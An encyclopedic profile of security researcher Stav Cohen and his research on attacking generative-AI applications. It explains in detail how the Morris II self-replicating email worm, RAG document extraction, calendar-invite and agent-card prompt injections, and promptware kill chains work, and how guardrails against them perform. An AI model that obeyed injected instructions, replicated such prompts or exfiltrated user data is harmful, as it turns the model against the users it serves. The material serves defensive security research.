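# Stav Cohen: research on attacks against applications built on generative AI

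## Stav Cohen's career and the ideas his research rests on

Stav Cohen is a security researcher at Zenity, a company that protects AI agents, and a PhD student at the Technion, Israel Institute of Technology. He studies attacks on programs built around generative AI models. His best-known projects are Morris II (2024), an experimental worm that spreads between AI email assistants, and a 2025 study in which he and two colleagues took over Google's Gemini assistants with a calendar invitation. In both attacks, the attacker writes text that the victim's software passes to a model, and the model follows it as an instruction. Neither attack needs a stolen password or a conventional programming error.

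### Studies, teaching and a summer in New York

Stav Cohen took a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Open University of Israel and a master's in artificial intelligence at the Technion, according to his profile on The Org, a website of company staff charts. That profile is the only source found for where he took his bachelor's and for the subject of his master's. His doctorate is in the Technion's Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences, according to the American Technion Society's *A New Cyberattack Is Worming Its Way In* (2024). He has taught there since October 2022. His own site lists courses on machine learning for investment portfolios, big data, software engineering and information visualization, and Excellent Instructor Awards in 2024 and 2025.

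From August to November 2023, Cohen was a research intern at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York, where he worked on the security of models that accept images or sound as well as text. The worm research began there. The American Technion Society describes the internship as part of his master's studies but called him a PhD candidate by March 2024, so he must have started the doctorate in between.

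That summer is also why some reports call him a Cornell Tech student. A Cornell student wrote the original Morris worm of 1988, and Cohen and his co-authors said they chose the name Morris II because two Cornell Tech students, Cohen and Nassi, had made the new one. That description was loose, since Cohen was a Technion student on an internship of a few months and Nassi was a postdoctoral researcher.

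### Zenity

Cohen now works on Zenity's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. A May 2026 copy of his site gives his start date as "September 2026", which cannot be right. The Org lists September 2025, which fits with the date of his first post, 8 October 2025, on *Stav Cohen*, his author page at Zenity Labs, the company's research arm.

Zenity sells software that tracks a customer's AI agents and what each can reach, and enforces limits on them (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). On 3 December 2026, the network company F5 agreed to buy Zenity for about $700 million, four months after Zenity raised $125 million from investors (Dina, 2026, *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*). The deal still needs regulators' approval. As an example of the danger, F5's product chief cited an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation,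 the method Cohen and his colleagues had used to get into Gemini.

His posts for Zenity test new products. Two from October 2025 examine AgentKit, OpenAI's kit for building agents, and its built-in protections. One from December examines Atlas, OpenAI's browser. In February 2026 he and João Donato wrote about OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where content they had planted triggered more than 1,000 agent installations around the world. Two posts from 3 March 2026 cover Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. A November 2026 copy of Zenity Labs' *Authors* page still lists him, with eight articles.

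The Comet work is the most serious of these. A colleague writing for Zenity credits Cohen with the attack and describes how it works. The victim asks Comet to accept a meeting invitation, which contains hidden text that leads the agent to a website with further instructions. The agent then reads private files on the victim's computer and sends their contents to the attacker. In one run, Comet displayed a warning, but only after sending the data. Zenity reported the flaw to Perplexity on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. The second March post describes an attack that starts the same way but targets the victim's password manager.

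### Water networks and other systems with people in them

Cohen describes his doctoral subject, which includes attacks on assistants, as the secure use of generative AI in "cyber-physical-human systems", in which software controls physical equipment and people take part in the decisions. His standard example is a smart water network, where sensors report on the state of the system, software adjusts pumps and valves, and operators step in when something looks wrong. A generative model could help operators spot a fault or an intrusion early, but it could also give an intruder another way to reach the pumps.

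Cohen worked on WaCSim, a tool that simulates a water system and its computer network so that researchers can study cyberattacks on them. It was presented at the water-engineering conference EWRI 2025. He also lists an unfinished paper on detecting intrusions in water supply networks with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Cohen puts AI assistants in the same family as these water systems. The Gemini study makes this grouping more plausible, since some of its attacks opened windows and switched on a boiler.

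### Co-authors

Ben Nassi co-wrote all of Cohen's attack papers. Before he turned to language models, Nassi was known for unusual ways of extracting secrets from hardware, such as recovering cryptographic keys from video of a device's power light. According to his website, he earned a doctorate at Ben-Gurion University, then held a postdoctoral post at Cornell Tech and a research fellowship at the Technion before joining the faculty at Tel Aviv University.

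Ron Bitton worked with Cohen and Nassi on the worm and on the 2024 paper on promptware, their name for prompts built to behave like malware. He had already written with Nassi in 2023. TechRadar's article on the worm, *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, lists Cohen at the Technion, Nassi at Cornell Tech and Bitton at the software company Intuit. Bitton did not work on the Gemini study. Its third author is Or Yair, who leads a research team at the security company SafeBreach. The study's website lists Nassi under both Tel Aviv University and the Technion.

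### Talks, and where to find Cohen's own words

Nearly all of Cohen's documented talks fall in the second half of 2025, and most present the Gemini study under its title, *Invitation Is All You Need!*

- **6 August 2025, Black Hat USA, Las Vegas.** The Gemini study, with Nassi and Yair. The date comes from SafeBreach's announcement, which survives in TechIntelPro's *SafeBreach Labs to Present AI and Windows Vulnerabilities* (2025). Witts (2025), in *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, reported from the conference and names all three speakers.
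- **10 August 2025, DEF CON 33, Las Vegas.** The same talk, 45 minutes long. The programme entry, DEF CON's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), has Cohen as a presenter.
- **2025, SecTor, Toronto.** *One Agent to Rule Them All*, on how one malicious agent can take over a group of cooperating agents. The video description, which names seven contributors, is Peleg, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *One Agent to Rule Them All*. The Gemini talk was on the programme too, according to Zenity's *Black Hat SecTor*, but without speakers' names, so Cohen's part in that session is likely rather than certain.
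- **2025, CODE BLUE, Japan, second day.** The Gemini study again. The official entry, Yair and Nassi (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, includes Cohen among the speakers.
- **Black Hat Europe, no date.** Cohen names this conference on his site without a title or a year, and the claim rests on that page alone.

Journalists rarely quote Cohen. IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate new kind of cyberattack* (2024), for example, names the three researchers who created the worm but quotes Nassi, from an interview in *Wired*. Even Zenity's announcement of the Comet findings (2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, instead of Cohen. The American Technion Society's article does quote Cohen, but about his doctorate, which he hopes will "not only fortify security measures but also optimize the overall performance" of physical systems. His recorded talks and his posts for Zenity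 are better sources for his views on the attacks themselves.

### How text takes over an email assistant

Cohen and his co-authors call any program that sends text to a generative AI model and acts on the result a GenAI-powered application. An email assistant is one example. Suppose Anna gets an email from a supplier and presses a button to have her assistant draft a reply. The assistant combines the developer's standing instructions (be polite, write in the user's name), Anna's request and the supplier's message into one long text, the prompt. It then sends the prompt to a model and shows Anna the draft that the model returns.

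Anna would see three texts by three authors, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and computes each new token from all the earlier ones. Developers can put labels around the supplier's message and train the model to give their own instructions more weight. Both help, but the labels are just more tokens in the same sequence, and training makes a wrong response less likely without ruling it out.

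In older software, a program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database will not run the name as a command. Language models have no such separation; in Zenity's words, they "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". Better engineering may not remove a second difficulty, which is that the assistant is supposed to respond to requests in the mail. If the supplier writes "please confirm the date by Friday", a good draft confirms the date. The form of a sentence doesn't show whether Anna would want the assistant to meet the request.

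**Prompt injection** is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into a discount, and indirect if the attacker hides it in material that the application reads. For example, the supplier's message might include a line instructing the assistant to copy Anna's recent invoices into the reply when she presses the usual button. Nassi and colleagues distinguish the two types by whether the user is the attacker (direct) or the victim (indirect). Nassi's home page includes a line, presumably as a demonstration, instructing any AI that summarises the page to pass on a request for the reader's Google login.

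Comet had the same weakness before Cohen's posts about it. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Willison (2025) relayed a finding by the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, that when a user asked Comet to summarize a web page, it gave the page's text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions.

A **jailbreak** is a prompt that makes a model ignore the limits its developer set. If the model behind Anna's assistant normally refuses to write threats, a prompt that makes it write one is a jailbreak. Prompt injection is different, though people often confuse the two. The invoice attack needs no jailbreak, because the assistant copies text into emails every day. Promptware often uses both, and Nassi and colleagues treat injection as the way in and a jailbreak as a way to gain more power once inside.

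Anna's drafts would improve if the prompt included what she had agreed with the supplier last month, but her whole mailbox won't fit. **Retrieval-augmented generation**, or RAG, fetches only the stored documents most similar to the request and gives them to the model as context. A second model first converts every stored email into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program converts the new message in the same way and compares its vector with each stored one, commonly using the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q is the new message's vector and d is a stored email's. The closer the value is to 1, the more alike the texts. The few emails with the highest scores go into the prompt.

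This helps an attacker, because anyone can add a document to Anna's store by sending her an email. The email can sit in her mailbox for weeks and take effect when she writes about something similar, even if she is answering a different email.

So far the worst result is a bad draft, which Anna may notice before she sends it. An **agent** can act without that review. It is a component that uses a model to carry out tasks with tools, such as a calendar or a browser. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there until the task is done. Injected text can therefore cause an action, and each tool result adds more outside text to the prompt.

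If Anna wants to answer the supplier and offer a meeting on Thursday, the job needs both her mail and her calendar. Larger systems give such jobs to an **orchestrator**, a model that plans a task and assigns its steps to other agents. An instruction that enters through the mail agent can then reach the orchestrator and trigger the calendar agent or any other agent in the system. Zenity's researchers use the term "intent collision" for a planning failure in which the agent merges the user's harmless request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan.

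The usual defence is a **guardrail**, a check on a model's input, output or actions that is meant to block harmful behaviour. Many guardrails rely on models themselves, so they also work by likelihood, and an attacker can try to mislead them. Perplexity's fix for Comet included a check of this softer kind, more frequent requests for the user's confirmation, but a rule in the browser's code is what stopped Cohen's attack. It keeps the agent away from local files, whatever the model's output. Zenity found a gap in the first version of the rule in January 2026, and Perplexity closed it the day it heard. Rules like this are much stronger than a model's judgement, but each one removes something the agent can do. Anna's assistant could wait for her click before sending anything, but its developer can't forbid it to read mail from strangers, because she uses it for that.

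## The Morris II worm and the guardrail against it

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next, usually by exploiting a software flaw. Morris II spreads from one mailbox to the next in emails that contain an adversarial self-replicating prompt. This prompt makes a model copy it into the model's output and also carry out a harmful task. When an email assistant sends that output to someone, it also sends the worm.

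### Three versions of the paper

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, March 2024) presented two forms of the worm. One was placed in the text of an email and collected personal data. The researchers ran it on Gemini Pro and ChatGPT 4.0, using 50 real emails from one author's university account. The other was placed in a picture and spread advertising. To make it, they changed the pixels of an advertisement so slightly that it looked the same, and tested it on LLaVA, an open model that can read images. LLaVA classified the original email as spam but the altered one as a message to forward, which would make the email program pass it on. Making the picture required a copy of the model, while the text worm needs only the access any customer has.

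In a January 2025 revision, Cohen and colleagues dropped the image-based worm, tested the text worm on far more email and added a guardrail, the Virtual Donkey. They had already described this RAG-based worm in a September 2024 paper, alongside a separate attack that extracts documents. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) presented the final version, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, later in 2025 at ACM CCS, a major computer security conference. In it, they call the worm RAGworm and the guardrail DonkeyRail. The tests changed between versions, so it matters which version a result comes from.

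### How one infection leads to the next

An application is at risk from the worm if it accepts messages from outside, automatically stores them in the database it later retrieves from, exchanges messages with other copies of the application, and uses retrieved documents when it writes those messages. If any of these four properties is missing, the worm cannot spread. An assistant that only summarises mail for its owner is still vulnerable to prompt injection, but it cannot pass the injection on.

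Suppose Anna's assistant has all four. The attacker sends her an email that opens with ordinary business text and has the prompt further down. The assistant stores it with the rest of her mail. Later a customer, Carla, writes to ask about an order, and Anna has the assistant draft a reply. The assistant retrieves the stored emails most similar to Carla's, including the attacker's. The model follows the instructions in the attacker's email, so the draft answers Carla's question but also repeats the prompt and lists private details from Anna's other retrieved emails. Once the reply goes out, Carla's assistant stores it too, and the worm has spread to her assistant. The same thing can happen when Anna writes a new email or asks the assistant to expand a draft.

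The prompt has three working parts. A jailbreak gets the model to put the attacker's instructions ahead of the developer's limits. A replication instruction makes it copy all three parts into its answer. The third part is the task, such as collecting phone numbers or adding a link to a fraudulent website. Harmless text surrounds them. The 2024 paper writes this as

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

where G is the model, x is the self-replicating prompt, w and y are the text around it, and ‖ means "joined to". The prompt x comes out as it went in, ready for the next model. The payload, the result of the harmful task, changes at every hop, because each model writes it afresh from a new victim's mail.

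Morris II doesn't send the stolen data to the attacker. The prompt controls what the assistant writes, but the email program determines the recipient, so Anna's private details go to Carla. An attacker who wrote to Anna again would presumably get some of them in a reply, but Cohen and his coauthors don't design the attack around that. They say the attacker's role ends at launch and that this version aims to embarrass people by exposing their information to one another. Using the worm for spam, phishing or propaganda, however, doesn't require sending anything back to the attacker.

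### How well it spread

The worm spreads only if retrieval picks the infected email and the model then copies the prompt. The March 2024 tests had already shown the main difficulty, which is that putting more emails in the context helps the first step but hurts the second. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini Pro copied the prompt and leaked data every time, but retrieval picked the infected email for only 5–10% of incoming messages. With 35 or more, retrieval picked it at least 65% of the time, but Gemini Pro copied the prompt and leaked data in at most 30% of cases. The worm spread best with 20 to 30 emails, once for every two to five messages received.

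For the 2025 revision the authors used the public archive of emails from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They picked 20 employees at random and 100 emails from each, 2,000 in all, and added the worm to every mailbox. Then they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write replies, expand drafts and write new emails from a subject line, 1,000 times each. Their combined success rate multiplies three others:

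- how often retrieval picked the worm;
- how often the output contained an exact copy of the prompt;
- how often at least one private detail leaked.

With 20 emails as context, the combined rate was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts, so the authors expect one new infection for every five emails. This estimate is cautious because it counts only exact copies of the prompt, and a slightly altered copy might still work. The rate was lower for new emails, whose subject lines, unlike the worm's opening text, didn't mention Enron.

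The worm's opening text strongly affected how often the assistant retrieved it. Cohen and his colleagues tried five openings, and the best was the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, its selection included the worm with this opening 77.1% of the time, against 19.5% for a worm that opened with friendly congratulations. The researchers conclude that naming an organisation makes it easier to target. But an email chosen at random would be retrieved 70% of the time, so the Enron text did only slightly better than chance.

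The same problem affects the one-in-five figure. Twenty emails are a fifth of these small mailboxes, but only 0.2% of a mailbox with 10,000 emails. There, the worm would have to resemble the victim's current business much more closely to be retrieved. The test is therefore better evidence of what happens after retrieval than of how often retrieval would happen in a real office.

Models copied the worm reliably once it was in their context. The authors passed it through 20 employees in a row, in 50 random orders, and put it into the context at every step instead of waiting for retrieval. Replication and the payload succeeded together more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails the model had as context. With ten emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%.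 These models are from 2024, and the rates don't transfer to current ones.

The worm copied itself more reliably than it stole accurate data. In a test where it collected only email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output were wrong with 10 emails as context, and 37% were wrong with 100. Gemini 1.5 Flash often made up an address to match a person's name in an old thread.

Cohen and colleagues report in the CCS paper that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within the first one to three days, depending on how many emails people send per day. The total grows faster than linearly because every new host starts infecting others. At the earlier rate of one infection per five emails, 20 infections take 100 emails, or 33 to 100 a day. Those emails also have to reach 20 different people who use vulnerable assistants and don't yet have the worm. That may be realistic for a busy sales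 team, but many people write mostly to the same few colleagues.

### The guardrail

The worm has to copy itself, so the Virtual Donkey looks for the copy. The guardrail is named after the Concrete Donkey, a weapon in the video game *Worms*. After the model writes a draft, the guardrail compares it with every email in the prompt. It computes three standard measures of overlap: BLEU counts short runs of words that the texts share, METEOR also gives credit for partial matches, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A small statistical classifier takes the highest value of each measure. If it detects a worm, the user gets a warning and decides whether to send the draft.

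The guardrail is cheap to run because it needs no second call to a language model. Cohen and colleagues considered having another model judge each draft, but thought it too slow and expensive. They also considered storing mail only from known senders, which would deprive the assistant of useful context. More seriously, that rule could keep the attacker's first email out of Anna's database, but it would not keep the worm out of Carla's, because Carla would receive it from Anna, whom she knows.

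The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 drafts based on Enron mail, half of which contained a worm. At its best setting, it caught every worm in the test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean drafts. DonkeyRail has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%, and it adds a delay of 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds.

Worms make up much less than half of real mail, so even a false-positive rate of 0.015 can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company's assistants write 10,000 drafts and one of them carries a worm. The guardrail catches the worm but also flags 1.5% of the other 9,999 drafts, or about 150. Since the Virtual Donkey leaves the decision to the user, people who have dismissed dozens of false warnings may well dismiss the real one.

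The authors also tested the guardrail on worms and emails that it had not seen in training. The table gives the results for the classifier that uses all three measures. The last column shows the false alarms when the threshold is adjusted so that the guardrail catches every worm in that test.

| Test | Worms caught, default threshold | False alarms, default threshold | False alarms when it catches every worm |
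|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail, original worm | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New task: cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New task: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New task: shop advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 new jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default threshold, the guardrail works well on new tasks and new jailbreaks. It does much worse on a second email collection, Hillary Clinton's mail from her time as secretary of state, where it misses about one worm in 16 and flags one clean draft in eight. A company would probably have to retrain it on its own mail. The last column also casts doubt on perfect detection, because catching the last few worms can mean flagging most clean drafts, and a defender who has never seen a new worm wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

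### Objections and reactions

Cohen and colleagues attacked an email program that they had written themselves. They did so for ethical reasons, keeping the worm on virtual machines on their own laptops to avoid releasing it. They also reported the findings to OpenAI and Google, though they blamed the design of the applications and not the models. *AgentWorm* (2026), a later paper on worms among AI agents, dismisses such tests as "toy sandboxes" that rest on strong assumptions about the application. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* noted that they had not tried a publicly available assistant. The code later published with the CCS paper includes a demonstration of the full attack on Gemini Workspace, the assistant in Google's office software. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on a real product, but it gives no success rate.

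Another objection, which the authors accept, is that anyone who reads the draft can see the worm. They reply that an attacker can hide the prompt from view, but the stolen data stays visible. Anna would have to send Carla a list of private phone numbers without noticing, although a sentence of advertising would be easier to miss. The chance that a user reads the draft also limits what the authors can mean by calling the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the application must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically. If Anna reviews her drafts, the worm depends on her pressing "send". An assistant that answers mail on its own removes that obstacle, and the 2024 paper also considered such assistants.

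The authors never tested their guardrail, the Virtual Donkey, against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the guardrail works and designs the worm around it. They acknowledge this and say the guardrail makes attacks harder but doesn't rule the worm out. That seems right, since all the unseen worms in their tests came from people who weren't trying to fool it.

Press coverage in March 2024 was alarmed and sometimes imprecise. Dark Reading's headline, *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*, is misleading because the worm poisons an application's database and leaves the model unchanged. The subheading is better and traces the problem to "data overlapping with control", a weakness the researchers compare to older attacks on databases. Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here😱 #ComPromptMized* (2024) quoted the researchers' estimate, from *Wired*'s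 first report, that such worms would appear in the wild in "two to three years", a period that ends in March 2027. In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis* still treated Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence that one was spreading through public email systems.

### Later worms among AI agents

Morris II acts only when a similarity search happens to retrieve it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that avoids this dependence by writing itself into files that an agent reloads automatically. It also spreads between different agent frameworks, the software kits people use to build agents, and needs no human action.

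*AgentWorm* targets OpenClaw, the personal agent that Cohen and Donato had written about in February. It attacks OpenClaw's actual design instead of a simplified program, and its worm also persists in the agents it infects. The paper describes earlier worms as "single-hop" attacks that stop once the retrieved emails change. "Single-hop" is unfair to Morris II, which Cohen's team followed through 20 hops, but the dependence on retrieved emails is a real limit.

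*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes similar behaviour among simulated agents. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red, its internal automated system for attacking its own models, had produced self-replicating prompt injections, which the agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation and plans to train future models against self-reproduction. Outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write and send content, which would help even when the training fails.

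All of these worms are text, and they run on whatever model the victim's software already uses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, which made headlines in June 2026. This worm is a program that uses a language model to break into ordinary computers, whether or not their owners use AI. It looks for weaknesses in each machine and works out an attack. When it takes over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installs its own copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on less powerful machines then use that model for their reasoning.

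Wright (2026), in *'A Fundamentally New Threat'*, reported that the researchers ran the worm in an isolated network of Linux, Windows and smart devices with common corporate weaknesses such as reused passwords. In seven days without human help, it identified an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities and spread to 20.4 machines, and in one case it reached a seventh generation of copies. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, noted that some experts don't see cause for panic.

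The defences also differ. An older worm uses a fixed list of software flaws, so fixing them stops it, but the June worm can look for others. Morris II uses no software flaw, so the applications it targets need a different design, such as an assistant that doesn't store strangers' mail or send unreviewed drafts.

Zhou and Freeman (2026) take the June idea further in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Their experiments at Anthropic suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. Such a worm would carry the model with it. It might take days to double in number, but it would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off. By contrast, when the victims' assistants all use a model in the cloud, the company that runs it could, in principle, block Morris II for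 all of them at once.

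## Promptware: attacks on applications that retrieve data, plan and delegate

A chatbot that only answers questions can't spread Morris II, but an attacker can still make it reveal the documents it draws on for its answers. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) did this to a medical chatbot in *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*.

### Stealing a chatbot's documents

The chatbot answers each question using the documents in its database that are most similar to the question. Earlier attacks on such chatbots obtained single facts. One kind tests whether the database contains a particular document, which the attacker has to supply. Another extracts items such as phone numbers, so the attacker has to know what kind of information to ask for. Cohen and colleagues add a jailbreak that makes the model return all the documents in its context, whatever they contain.

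Any user can try this if the chatbot replies automatically and accepts many questions. The user must also know which embedding algorithm (the model that turns texts into vectors) the chatbot uses and be able to run it. An attacker might do this to expose patients, or to copy the data behind a paid service and build a rival.

One query yields only the few documents that the chatbot retrieved for it, so the attacker needs queries that retrieve different documents each time. Every query starts with the same jailbreak, p, followed by some further text, s. The attacker chooses a target vector t and looks for an s that satisfies

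sim(E(p ‖ s), t) > c

where E is the embedding algorithm, sim is cosine similarity and c is a threshold. The search swaps the tokens of s one at a time and keeps the swaps that bring the query closer to the target.

The authors compared three extraction methods. The simplest fills s with random tokens and has no target. The second draws random targets from the range of vectors that English text produces. The third, adaptive method averages the vectors of the documents stolen so far and chooses a target unlike that average.

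They tested each method with 800 queries on a database of 1,000 real patient-doctor conversations, with 20 documents retrieved per query and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model. The adaptive method extracted 80.6% of the documents, while each of the others extracted less than 20%. Since the second method used the same token search as the third, most of the gain came from using earlier answers to choose the next target.

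The adaptive method's extraction rate depended heavily on context size. With 5 documents per query instead of 20, the rate was 43.4%, and with 10 it was 64.5%. The rate also varied with the embedding algorithm. It was 98.8% with MPNet, 90.9% with Nomic, 91.0% with the smallest of three sizes of GTE, and about 80% with the two larger ones. The attack also depends on how fully the model follows the attacker's instructions. Gemini 1.0 Pro returned only about four of the 20 documents in its context, which cut the total extracted to 42.9%.

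The abstract's range of 80% to 99.8% is therefore the share of the 1,000 documents that the attacker had obtained at least once after 800 queries, under favourable settings. The highest rate in the results is 98.8%, so 99.8% is probably a misprint. The database was also so small that the 800 queries retrieved 16 times its contents, or 16,000 documents counting repeats. The conversations came from a collection of about 100,000, and stealing all of them would take at least 5,000 queries even if no document came up twice. The chatbot was also an easy target because the authors' instructions to it didn't say that the documents were private.

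None of the six guardrails the authors considered fully prevents this attack. Keeping strangers' text out of the database doesn't help, because the attacker adds no text. Limiting each user's queries slows the attacker down, but the attacker can open more accounts. A minimum similarity score would block queries that match nothing well, but the attacker can make them match better. Limiting input length, filtering for jailbreaks and human review all help somewhat. The authors expect a combination of guardrails to make the attack much more laborious with little effect on ordinary users, but they did not test this. Model developers also keep patching jailbreaks, although an earlier study they cite found some that lasted more than 240 days.

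### Why a jailbreak matters more when a model can act

A month earlier, *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) had introduced the word "promptware" for attacks on applications that do more than answer questions. The paper starts from the sceptical view that jailbreaks are interesting to AI researchers but hardly a security problem. On this view, someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make explosives could have found the instructions on the web, and nobody gains much by getting a chatbot to insult them.

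Cohen and co-authors accept this for chatbots, but argue that many applications now use a model's output to decide what to do next, so an attacker who controls the output also controls the program, within the limits of its permissions. The victim can then be the company that runs the application or a user who never saw the prompt.

I think the concession about chatbots is the weaker half of this argument.

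It assumes that a model can't tell its user anything they couldn't find with a web search, which becomes less true as models improve. The part of the argument about applications doesn't depend on that assumption.

Both demonstrations in the paper use a "plan and execute" design. The application sends the model a request, a list of tools and some example plans. The model returns a sequence of steps, which the application runs in order, passing each step's output to the next. An attacker may be able to learn the steps from the application's code or by getting the model to reveal its prompts. The attacker can then draw the steps as a finite state machine, a diagram of the application's possible states and the outputs that move it from one to another, and write an input that pushes the application along a chosen path.

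The first target was an email assistant that finds a free date, drafts a reply, checks whether the draft is safe and rewrites it if it isn't. The attacker's email contains an adversarial self-replicating prompt that makes the model write about a subject the check rejects. Rewriting doesn't help, because the prompt has copied itself into the draft and the model follows it again. The assistant alternates between checking and rewriting without ever finishing, and each model call costs money. This is a denial-of-service attack, one that stops a system from serving its users. Cohen and co-authors suggest limiting the number of model calls, which would end the loop.

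In the second attack, called an "advanced promptware threat", the attacker knows nothing about how the application works. The prompt jailbreaks the model, then gets it to identify the application it is running in and the valuable assets it can reach. The model then lists the damage it could do, picks one item and carries it out. The prompt carries the model's answers from one call to the next so that later steps can use them.

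The target was a shop's chatbot that turned customers' requests into database commands, using a description of two tables, one for products and one for customer accounts. The attacker, posing as a customer, sent general questions that didn't mention shopping. The model identified its role as a shopping assistant, went through several kinds of damage and wrote a command to cut every price by 10%. Its description of the shop's data included credit card numbers and medical records, which neither table contained, but the command used the real product table.

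Cohen and colleagues built both applications themselves and give no success rate for either attack. They anticipate the objection that a real shop's database would refuse a chatbot's command to change prices, and reply that they wanted to show that a model can plan and carry out an attack on an unfamiliar application, and that the database's security is a separate matter. This is a fair defence of their claim about the model, but the shop would lose money only if the database accepted the command.

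Their countermeasures also don't include restricting permissions. They propose limiting input length and the number of model calls, and detecting jailbreaks and self-replicating prompts. Giving the chatbot read-only access to the product table would have prevented the discount even after a successful jailbreak.

### A malicious agent among cooperating agents

The shop's developer chose the chatbot's tools, but in larger systems an orchestrator can assign work to agents that other people wrote. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is a standard way for the orchestrator and these agents to communicate. Each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do, and the orchestrator uses the cards to choose an agent for each step.

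*One Agent to Rule Them All*, the 2025 talk by Peleg and colleagues, is about a weakness in this arrangement. The text of an outsider's card becomes part of the orchestrator's instructions. Suppose Anna's company wants a translation agent and considers one that an attacker has published. Its card describes the translation service but also contains a prompt injection. The orchestrator reads the card while choosing an agent, so the attack can begin before the malicious agent is given any work. The speakers say the attack can lead to denial of service, data theft, phishing and spread to other parts of the system. They also describe how an attacker can exploit people's trust in language models, together with the models' tendency to make things up, to get a user to install the malicious agent.

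Cohen's site lists this work as a preprint, but no full paper seems to be available, and little is public beyond the abstract and the recorded talk. Outsiders therefore can't check how often the attacks worked, or the abstract's claim that they went entirely undetected and looked like normal behaviour.

Later work by others supports the diagnosis. Li, Chu and colleagues describe six attacks on A2A systems, some targeting the supply of agents and others the protocol's logic. *We Have All the Cards* (November 2026), on securing agent cards, treats every card as untrusted, even one from an apparently legitimate provider. An attacker might publish a malicious card or break into an honest provider's website and replace its card. Either card can pass the protocol's format check because the injection sits in fields meant for free text. The orchestrator may then pick the attacker's agent for a sensitive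 task and hand over the details.

### Did Cohen introduce promptware?

Cohen writes on his site that he "introduced the concept of Promptware". The word seems to come from the August 2024 paper, but he shares the credit with Bitton and Nassi, who wrote it with him as first author. The underlying attack is older. In 2023, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*, which showed how an attacker can take over an application by planting instructions in material it retrieves. Their paper already discussed data theft and worms, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi credit it with opening the discussion of how secure such applications are.

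In the Gemini study they presented at DEF CON, Nassi, Cohen and Yair also apply the name to work that predates it, calling early experiments with direct prompt injection "early works of Promptware". This broad use of the word covers most of what people already called prompt injection or jailbreaking.

The definition of promptware has also changed. In August 2024, it was defined as a jailbreak plus commands for the harmful task. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) defines it as any input meant to exploit a model and the application's permissions for malicious activity within the application. Making the jailbreak optional is an improvement, since the invoice attack on Anna's assistant needed none.

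What the name adds is a shift of attention from the moment when an instruction gets in to everything that happens afterwards. The August 2024 paper already called its six steps a "kill chain", a security term for the stages of an attack, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt built their paper around the same idea. Their January 2026 version had five stages, and a February revision has seven:

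1. Initial access: the prompt reaches the model, by direct or indirect injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do things it would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the model works out what data and tools it can reach, as in the shop attack.
4. Persistence: the prompt stays in a mailbox, database or agent's memory, ready to act again.
5. Command and control: the model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
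6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, devices or services.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money or does other damage.

One of their examples is AgentFlayer, an attack on the code editor Cursor. Zenity published it in August 2025. The attacker sends a company a support request containing a prompt, and the company's software copies the request into the developers' task list. When a developer asks Cursor to summarise the open tasks, Cursor reads the prompt. If Cursor can run commands without approval, it then searches the developer's files for passwords and keys and sends them to the attacker. The prompt describes these secrets in disguised terms so that the model won't refuse. A defender could stop the attack at several points, for example by requiring approval for each command.

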